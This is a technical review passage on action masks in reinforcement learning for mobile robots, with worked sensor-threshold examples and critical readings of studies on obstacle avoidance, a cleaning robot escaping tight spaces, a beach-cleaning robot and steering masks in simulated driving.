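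A designer can allow only one convex subset of the safe commands. In the Seeker task, Stolz and colleagues draw a line that touches the obstacle on the robot's side and forbid every command that would take the robot across it. This blocks some safe commands, but the line turns as the robot moves sideways, so the robot can still get past the obstacle.

A discrete list of headings does not need this simplification. If the headings are 15 degrees apart, the drone has five safe ones on each side, and a masked agent can choose among all ten. Grams also extended two continuous methods to handle any number of intervals and compared them with penalties, projection, random replacement and both kinds of masking. Masking a discrete list was the only effective method for agents that trained without obstacles and met them only afterwards. For agents that trained with obstacles, the choice between projection,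 masking and one of the new methods depended on the task.

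## Action masks in mobile-robot obstacle avoidance experiments

Most experiments with action masks on mobile robots follow the same pattern. The robot measures its distance to nearby objects with ultrasonic sensors or a laser scanner (lidar). It chooses from a short list of motion commands, such as driving forward or turning left. Before each choice, a hand-written rule uses the latest readings to set which commands are masked. The robot trains in a simulator with randomly placed obstacles, and the researchers then test the finished policy in new simulated scenes, on a real robot, or both.

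A mask based on sensor readings needs no map, but its accuracy depends on those readings, and it usually accounts for only the next move.

### From five distance readings to a mask

Take a square robot with five ultrasonic sensors. Two of them sit at the front corners and face forward, and the other three face left, right and backwards. The robot has four commands, and the designer sets a minimum reading for each:

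| Command | Movement | Readings required |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 20 cm straight ahead | both front sensors at least 30 cm |
| Left | short arc to the left | left at least 25 cm, left front at least 15 cm |
| Right | short arc to the right | right at least 25 cm, right front at least 15 cm |
| Reverse | 20 cm straight back | rear at least 30 cm |

The robot now drives up to a cupboard that stands ahead of it on the right, next to a wall. The sensors report 60 cm on the left, 40 cm at the left front, 22 cm at the right front, 12 cm on the right and 80 cm at the rear. The program checks each command in turn:

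| Command | Check | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 40 is enough, but 22 is below 30 | 0 |
| Left | 60 and 40 are both enough | 1 |
| Right | 12 is below 25 | 0 |
| Reverse | 80 is enough | 1 |

Suppose the policy network gives driving forward a logit of 2, turning left a logit of 1, and reversing and the fourth command logits of 0. The robot would drive forward 61 per cent of the time without the mask. When the mask allows only turning left and reversing, the robot turns left 73 per cent of the time and reverses the other 27 per cent.

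The forward command needs 30 cm of space for a 20 cm movement because the robot's information is slightly old and slightly wrong. If $v$ is the robot's speed, $u$ the speed of an approaching obstacle, $T$ the duration of the movement, $\tau$ the delay between the measurement and the movement, and $e$ the largest sensor error, the reading has to be at least:

$$d_{\min} = (v + u)(T + \tau) + e$$

At 0.5 metres per second, the movement takes 0.4 seconds. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and an error of 3 cm, the robot needs a reading of at least 28 cm when it drives towards a wall, so 30 cm is enough if it can stop at once. Otherwise, the designer has to add the braking distance. For a pedestrian who walks towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, the same formula gives 98 cm. Using 98 cm for every obstacle protects the pedestrian but prevents the robot from driving up to a wall to clean beside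 it.

### How sensor errors make a mask wrong

A distance reading that is too short makes the mask block a safe move, and one that is too long makes it allow a collision. Readings that are too long are especially dangerous for a robot trained with a mask, because blocked commands receive no gradient and the network may never have learned to avoid them.

In the example, forward still has the highest logit. If the right front sensor misses its echo and reports open space, the mask permits forward, and the robot has a 67 per cent chance of driving into the cupboard. If the sensor misses 2 per cent of its echoes, the risk of collision is 1.3 per cent per decision and about 49 per cent over 50 decisions in similar places.

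The program could use the shortest of the last three readings, so that the mask would miss an obstacle only if the sensor missed three echoes in a row. If the misses are independent, this happens less than once in 100,000 decisions. But a smooth wall at a shallow angle can deflect every pulse away from the sensor, and then repeating the measurement doesn't help. The older readings also keep a command blocked for a while after a person has stepped out of the way.

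Some obstacles lie where the sensors can't detect them. A thin chair leg may fit between the two front beams, and a lidar that scans at a single height doesn't detect a table top above its beam or a low step beneath it. A robot may also detect an obstacle and then lose it from view. A recurrent network could retain information from the earlier readings, but the masked PPO in SB3-Contrib doesn't support recurrent networks, so a designer who uses that library has to add past readings to the observation instead.

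A sensor can also fail completely. If the program treats a missing reading as zero, it blocks every command that depends on that sensor. In the example, failures of the left and rear sensors would then leave the robot with no permitted command. If the program treats a missing reading as open space, the robot can keep moving, but without protection on that side.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning With Action Masking for Differential-Drive Robot Navigation Using Low-Cost Sensors*, Tsampazis, Kirtas and colleagues (2023) tested action masks on a differential-drive robot, which steers by running its left and right wheels at different speeds. The robot had only cheap ultrasonic and touch sensors. A simple mask blocked driving forward or turning when the robot detected an obstacle, and a second version switched between the ultrasonic and touch readings. The robot trained with masked PPO in the Webots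 simulator, on a graded series of computer-generated maps. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, report that the robot had a success rate above 98 per cent and coped well even with half of its distance sensors disabled.

The success rate is encouraging for cheap robots, but it reflects the graded maps as well as the mask. Touch sensors respond only after contact, so a mask that relies on them can stop the robot from pushing against an obstacle a second time but can't prevent the first bump. A robot may therefore reach its goal reliably and still hit things on the way.

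#### Obstacles that move

An action mask can use predictions of where moving obstacles will be. Delavari and colleagues describe two examples from driving. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) computed every position that surrounding vehicles could reach and blocked lane changes into those areas. If no safe action remained, adaptive cruise control took over. The PPO agent avoided all collisions on recorded German motorway traffic and learned substantially faster than an unprotected agent. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2018) used probable positions instead of all possible ones. Their agent learned to cross intersections without collisions, although probabilistic predictions cannot rule collisions out.

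In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Tracking Method for Monitoring Tasks*, Li, Yang and Chen (2025) studied a guardian robot that has to follow a person in its care past fixed and moving obstacles. They used an action mask to restrict the robot's movements so that it could better avoid the moving ones. They report that the robot followed its target more successfully and for longer, and adapted better to new targets. They also trained it in stages of increasing difficulty, so these gains come from the two methods combined.

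### A cleaning robot in tight spaces

Robot vacuum cleaners have to enter narrow places to clean them and sometimes can't get out. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Escaping*, trained a policy to free such a robot. Their robot is 35 cm square, with two driven wheels, a lidar that measures 500 distances around it, and an inertial sensor that helps it estimate its position.

#### Checking 42 commands quickly

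The mask adapts an idea from *HOPE* (2024), a planner for parking cars. For every steering angle, HOPE's mask gives the highest speed at which the car can complete the next step without a collision. The program uses these limits to adjust the action probabilities and clips the chosen speed to the safe range.

Zheng and colleagues needed a version for a robot that can turn on the spot. Checking every combination of speed and turning rate would take too long, but many combinations follow the same path. If the robot halves both its speed and its turning rate, it drives along the same arc and covers half the distance. The program therefore needs only one list of arcs, with turning radii of:

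$$r_i = 0.01 \times 2^i \text{ metres}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, 9$$

The arcs' radii range from 1 cm to 5.12 m. The robot can follow each arc forwards or backwards and to the left or right, which gives 40 commands, and two turns on the spot bring the total to 42. No command drives the robot exactly straight, but on the widest arc it drifts only about 4 mm sideways in 20 cm.

Before training, the program works out where the robot's outline would be after each command. For command $a$ and lidar beam $j$, it stores the distance $b_{a,j}$ from the lidar to that outline. When a new scan with distances $d_j$ arrives, the mask permits the command only if:

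$$d_j > b_{a,j} \quad \text{for every beam } j$$

Suppose the lidar sits at the centre of the robot, 17.5 cm behind its front edge, and a command moves the robot 5 cm forward. The stored distance for the front beam is then 22.5 cm. A reading of 22 cm blocks the command, while a reading of 24 cm permits it if the other beams are also clear. Computing the full mask takes at most 21,000 such comparisons, which a small computer can do in real time.

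Checking only the robot's end position works best for short movements. When a square robot turns by 90 degrees, its outline is the same at the end as at the start, but during the turn its corners stick out 7 cm further than its sides. For longer movements, the designer also has to check positions in between.

#### The effect of the mask

Zheng and colleagues trained the robot with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. They combined the mask with A\*, a conventional path-planning algorithm that took over during training whenever it found a route wide enough for the robot to turn freely. In the tests, the robot navigated without A\*.

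They trained for 20,000 episodes on 1,800 simulated scenes and tested each version with and without the two aids. The scenes could contain up to four difficult features, namely a narrow exit, little space around the robot, scattered obstacles with misleading gaps, and a long corridor. The success rates, with 200 scenes for each row, were:

| Difficult features | SAC alone | With the mask | With A\* guidance | With both |
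|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 65.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| One | 42.0% | 62.5% | 89.5% | 99.5% |
| Two | 38.5% | 55.0% | 89.5% | 94.5% |
| Three | 36.0% | 41.0% | 58.0% | 78.0% |
| Four | 20.0% | 23.5% | 29.0% | 75.1% |

On its own, the mask helped most in the easier scenes, and its gain of 3.5 percentage points in the hardest ones could be due to chance. When the robot already had A\* guidance, the mask helped more in the harder scenes. It added 46 points in scenes with all four difficult features, but only 2.5 points in scenes with none.

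A likely explanation is that the two aids solve different problems. A\* guides the robot to the target when there is plenty of room, but it doesn't help in tight spots. The mask helps there by removing commands that end in a collision, so the robot can practise the remaining ones for longer. Without guidance, a masked robot in a difficult scene may avoid collisions but never find the exit.

On a separate test set of 360 scenes, the success rate was 40 per cent for SAC alone, 47 per cent with the mask, 56 per cent with A\* guidance and 76 per cent with both. Zheng and colleagues report that the mask raised the success rate by 34.4 per cent, which is the relative increase from 56 to 76 per cent. They also state that A\* guidance reduced failures by 61.6 per cent, but that figure is the relative increase in successes from 47 to 76 per cent, and failures actually fell by about 54 per cent.

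This is the clearest robot experiment in favour of masking, but two features of the design may exaggerate the effect. The full system uses the mask both to filter commands and as an input to the network, so some of the gain may come from the extra information. The reward also covers only overlap with the target position, getting closer to it and saving time. It doesn't penalise collisions directly, so the unmasked robot had less incentive to avoid obstacles than in many other studies.

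#### Safety margins

Zheng and colleagues also tested conventional planners, and the results show how much depends on the size of a safety margin. These planners treat the square robot as a circle. The designer can choose a radius between half the robot's width, about 18 cm, and half its diagonal, about 25 cm. For the planner in the widely used robot software ROS, the results on the test set were:

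| Assumed radius | Planner found a path | Robot drove that path without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 cm | 100% | 0.3% |
| 20 cm | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| 23 cm | 76.1% | 63.5% |
| 25 cm | 45.8% | 90.8% |

With the smallest radius, the planner always found a path, but the robot almost always hit something because the path left no room for its corners. With the largest radius, the paths were fairly safe, but the planner missed more than half of the possible exits. The best compromise, 23 cm, freed the robot in 48 per cent of the scenes. Setting the margin of an action mask involves the same trade-off between collisions and missed exits, but the mask in this study avoids part of the problem because it uses the robot's true square outline.

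#### Tests on real machines

Zheng and colleagues tested the real robot in a narrow exit, a long corridor, the space around a chair and an enclosure with scattered obstacles, none of which had appeared in training. They report that the robot escaped every time and reacted to changes in its surroundings without planning a new route, but they don't say how many attempts it made. They acknowledge that its routes were longer and less smooth than they could have been, which they attribute to the end-to-end approach, in which one network turns sensor readings directly into commands. They didn't compare route lengths with and without the mask, so how much the mask contributed is unknown.

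*NeuralParker* (2026) presents a learned planner for parking in irregular spaces. Its main learned baseline is an adapted version of HOPE, including HOPE's action mask. For tests on a real vehicle, the study adds two planners based on conventional search. The learned planners differ in more than their use of a mask, so comparing them doesn't measure the mask's effect.

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare when the studies treat collisions differently. In its original form, HOPE lets a car back away after a collision and continue. The NeuralParker paper changed this rule for its comparison, so that a collision ends the attempt. A single wrong entry in the mask may delay the car by a few seconds under the original rule, but it makes the whole attempt fail under the new one.

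### A beach-cleaning robot

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-Real Robot Navigation with a Minimal Sensor Suite*, Cid Ampuero, Hermosilla and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with and without an action mask on a real robot. The robot weighs 30 kg, measures 1 metre by 70 cm and has four wide wheels for driving on sand. It navigates with a lidar and encoders that count wheel turns.

The mask in this study, unlike the previous ones, is meant to block commands the robot can't physically carry out, such as a turn tighter than its minimum turning radius. Cid Ampuero and colleagues don't describe a distance check in the mask, so both versions apparently had to learn obstacle avoidance from the reward. The reward included a penalty of 150 for a collision and a smaller one for driving too close.

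Each policy trained for 600,000 steps, or about three hours, in a simulated 20-by-20-metre area. The program placed cylinders and boxes there at random, all large enough for the lidar to detect reliably. The researchers then ran both policies on the robot without adjusting the training settings.

#### Success rate and reward in simulation

In the simulator, the unmasked robot had the higher success rate, at 94.3 per cent. The masked robot earned a higher reward, about 300 points per episode compared with 200, and its results varied less. Cid Ampuero and colleagues explain that the unmasked robot took longer routes and made more corrections.

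However, the reward is an unreliable measure of efficiency. It includes up to 5 points for each step in which the robot faces the goal and keeps a safe distance from obstacles, so a robot can also collect more points by taking longer. The success rate is more relevant because the robot has to arrive without hitting anything, and the mask didn't improve that rate.

#### Driving on sand

In the first real test, the robot drove across firm sand to a point 3 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side, with no obstacles. It drove straighter and swayed less with the action mask than without it. Cid Ampuero and colleagues measured accuracy by adding up the robot's distance from the target over the whole drive. This total was 5 per cent lower with the mask, and 17 per cent lower when they squared the distances. When they gave later moments more weight, the robot did about 2.6 per cent better without the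 mask.

The robot then had to drive around a square and a triangle, passing within 1 metre of each corner:

| Course | PPO | PPO with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Square, simulated | 27.9 s | 24.4 s |
| Square, firm sand | 112.5 s | 103.5 s |
| Triangle, simulated | 26.2 s | 22.8 s |
| Triangle, firm sand | 104.4 s | 116.7 s |

In simulation, the masked robot was 12 to 13 per cent faster on both courses. On firm sand, it was 8 per cent faster on the square but 12 per cent slower on the triangle, where it took smoother, wider curves. With only one time for each policy and course, either difference could be due to chance. The conclusion that the masked version consistently outperformed the unmasked one doesn't match the triangle result on sand or the success rate in simulation.

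In the only real-world test with an obstacle, a pedestrian crossed the robot's path. Both versions of the robot reached the goal. The masked version reacted without abrupt corrections and generally chose wider routes around obstacles, which is useful near people. But the test doesn't show which version collides less often, because it covered only one kind of encounter and both versions handled it.

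Cid Ampuero and colleagues tested only the masked version on the loose sand of a real beach. The robot came within the permitted metre of every corner, but its route was 8 per cent longer than the ideal line on the square and 21 per cent longer on the triangle. They attribute the extra distance to skidding and the corrections it required. An unmasked robot would have skidded too, so these figures don't show whether the mask lengthened the route.

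### Restricting consecutive turns

All the masks above depend on the robot's surroundings or on what it can physically do. They don't stop a robot in front of a wall from turning left, then right, then left again, because each turn may be safe by itself. A designer could prevent this by forbidding the sequences left-right-left and right-left-right. After a left turn and a right turn, the robot would have to turn right again, drive forward or reverse. No robot trial appears to have reported success or collision rates for such a ban.

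The closest example on a vehicle is the driving study by Delavari and colleagues. In the CARLA simulator, a car chose among 11 steering positions from −0.5 to 0.5, in steps of 0.1, and decided whether to accelerate. The mask permitted only steering positions within 0.2 of the previous one. If the last position was −0.1, for example, the car could choose any position from −0.3 to 0.1.

This rule is equivalent to a list of forbidden sequences of length two. Of the 121 possible pairs of consecutive steering positions, the mask permits 49 and forbids 72. The policy receives the current steering position as an input, so it has the memory it needs to learn under this rule. The rule smooths the steering but still permits a gentle alternation between −0.1 and 0.1. It also slows emergency manoeuvres, because the car needs five decisions to go from full left to full right.

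Delavari and colleagues compared the mask with the full list of steering positions and with a third design, in which the car chose a change of up to 0.2 instead of a position. The relative commands permit almost the same movements as the mask, except near the ends of the range. All three versions used PPO. The tests covered 11 routes, with five attempts at each:

| | Full list | Mask | Relative commands |
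|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps to reach the target reward | 1.88 million | 2.75 million | 1.02 million |
| Success on straight routes | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Success on routes with one turn | 75% | 25% | 70% |
| Success on routes with several turns | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on the full training route | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The masked car needed 46 per cent more training than the car with the full list. It did better on straight routes and worse on routes with one turn, but overall each car succeeded in 35 of 55 attempts. The relative commands led to 43 successes.

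In these tests the car always took the action it rated highest, so five attempts at the same route were probably very similar. There were only four routes with one turn, and the drop from 75 to 25 per cent may be due to just two of them. The mask's most consistent benefit was keeping the car closer to the middle of its lane. On straight routes, the masked car's average distance from the centre was less than half that of the car with the full list of actions.

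The mask and the relative commands took different amounts of time to train, even though they forbid nearly the same things. With the mask, the network has to learn separately what each of the 11 steering positions does, whereas with relative commands it learns only five changes, such as "slightly further left", that mean the same thing wherever the steering is. The way a designer expresses a restriction may therefore affect learning speed as much as the restriction itself. Neither design helped when the steering range was twice as wide, and all the cars with that range earned less reward and learned less steadily.

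Some evidence from outside vehicle control suggests that restricting action sequences can speed up learning. *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning using Action Masking* (Müller and Sabatelli, 2022), cited by Delavari and colleagues, tested two masks on traffic lights. One permitted only legal changes from one signal phase to the next, and the other suppressed erratic switching that would annoy drivers. The masked PPO agents learned faster and more steadily than the unmasked ones and earned higher rewards. Preventing sudden changes is less of a drawback for a traffic light than for a car, though, because a car sometimes needs to swerve.

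### Where masks helped

Three of the studies compared the same learning method with and without a mask and reported figures for both. Their results are mixed:

| Study | Better with the mask | No clear difference | Worse with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | escapes from tight simulated spaces, with A\* guidance | hardest scenes without guidance | – |
| Cid Ampuero and colleagues | time on the square course, smoothness | reaching the goal past a pedestrian | success in simulation, time on the real triangle |
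| Delavari and colleagues | straight routes, position in the lane | total number of successes | training time, routes with one turn |

The mask helped most when it removed many commands that would have caused an immediate collision. In a tight space, most of the cleaning robot's 42 commands may cause one. The masks on the beach robot and the simulated car removed impossible turns and sudden steering changes, which made driving smoother but didn't raise either vehicle's success rate. This explanation is tentative because the three studies also used different tasks and learning methods.

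#### Whether the mask stayed on

The Craftax experiments showed that a masked agent can perform much worse without its mask, so it matters whether the mask was active in the robot tests. The cleaning robot's mask is part of the system that runs on the robot. Cid Ampuero and colleagues attribute the beach robot's straighter driving to the mask's effect on the choice of commands, which suggests that the mask was active, but they don't mention it when describing the robot's software.

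The beach robot and the simulated car both used the masked PPO from SB3-Contrib. According to the library's documentation, its ordinary evaluation tools don't test a masked model properly, so a program has to call special versions that apply the mask. Using the ordinary tools by mistake would make the masked agent look worse than it is. This could in principle explain a lower success rate in simulation, although nothing in either study indicates that it happened.

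Keeping the mask on also helps when the surroundings change. The mask can keep an agent from hitting obstacles even if it never encountered any in training, as in Grams's drone experiments. If a real robot relies on the mask in this way, the quality of its sensors after training matters as much as that of its policy.

#### Collisions during training

The main reason to restrict a robot while it learns is to prevent harmful trials, but none of the three comparisons reports how many collisions occurred during training. They report success rates, rewards, times and routes for the finished policies. A robot with a good mask should collide less while it learns, and the cleaning robot's collisions could be close to zero.

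The robots also learned entirely in simulators, where a collision does no damage and the simulated sensors may be more accurate than real ones. Their masks were therefore never tested with an untrained policy on a real robot, which has to cope with missed echoes, delays and slipping wheels. Kruusmaa and colleagues' small robot learned from real collisions, but without a mask. To measure the protection directly, researchers would have to train the same real robot with and without a mask and count every contact, including those the mask permitted because a sensor was wrong.
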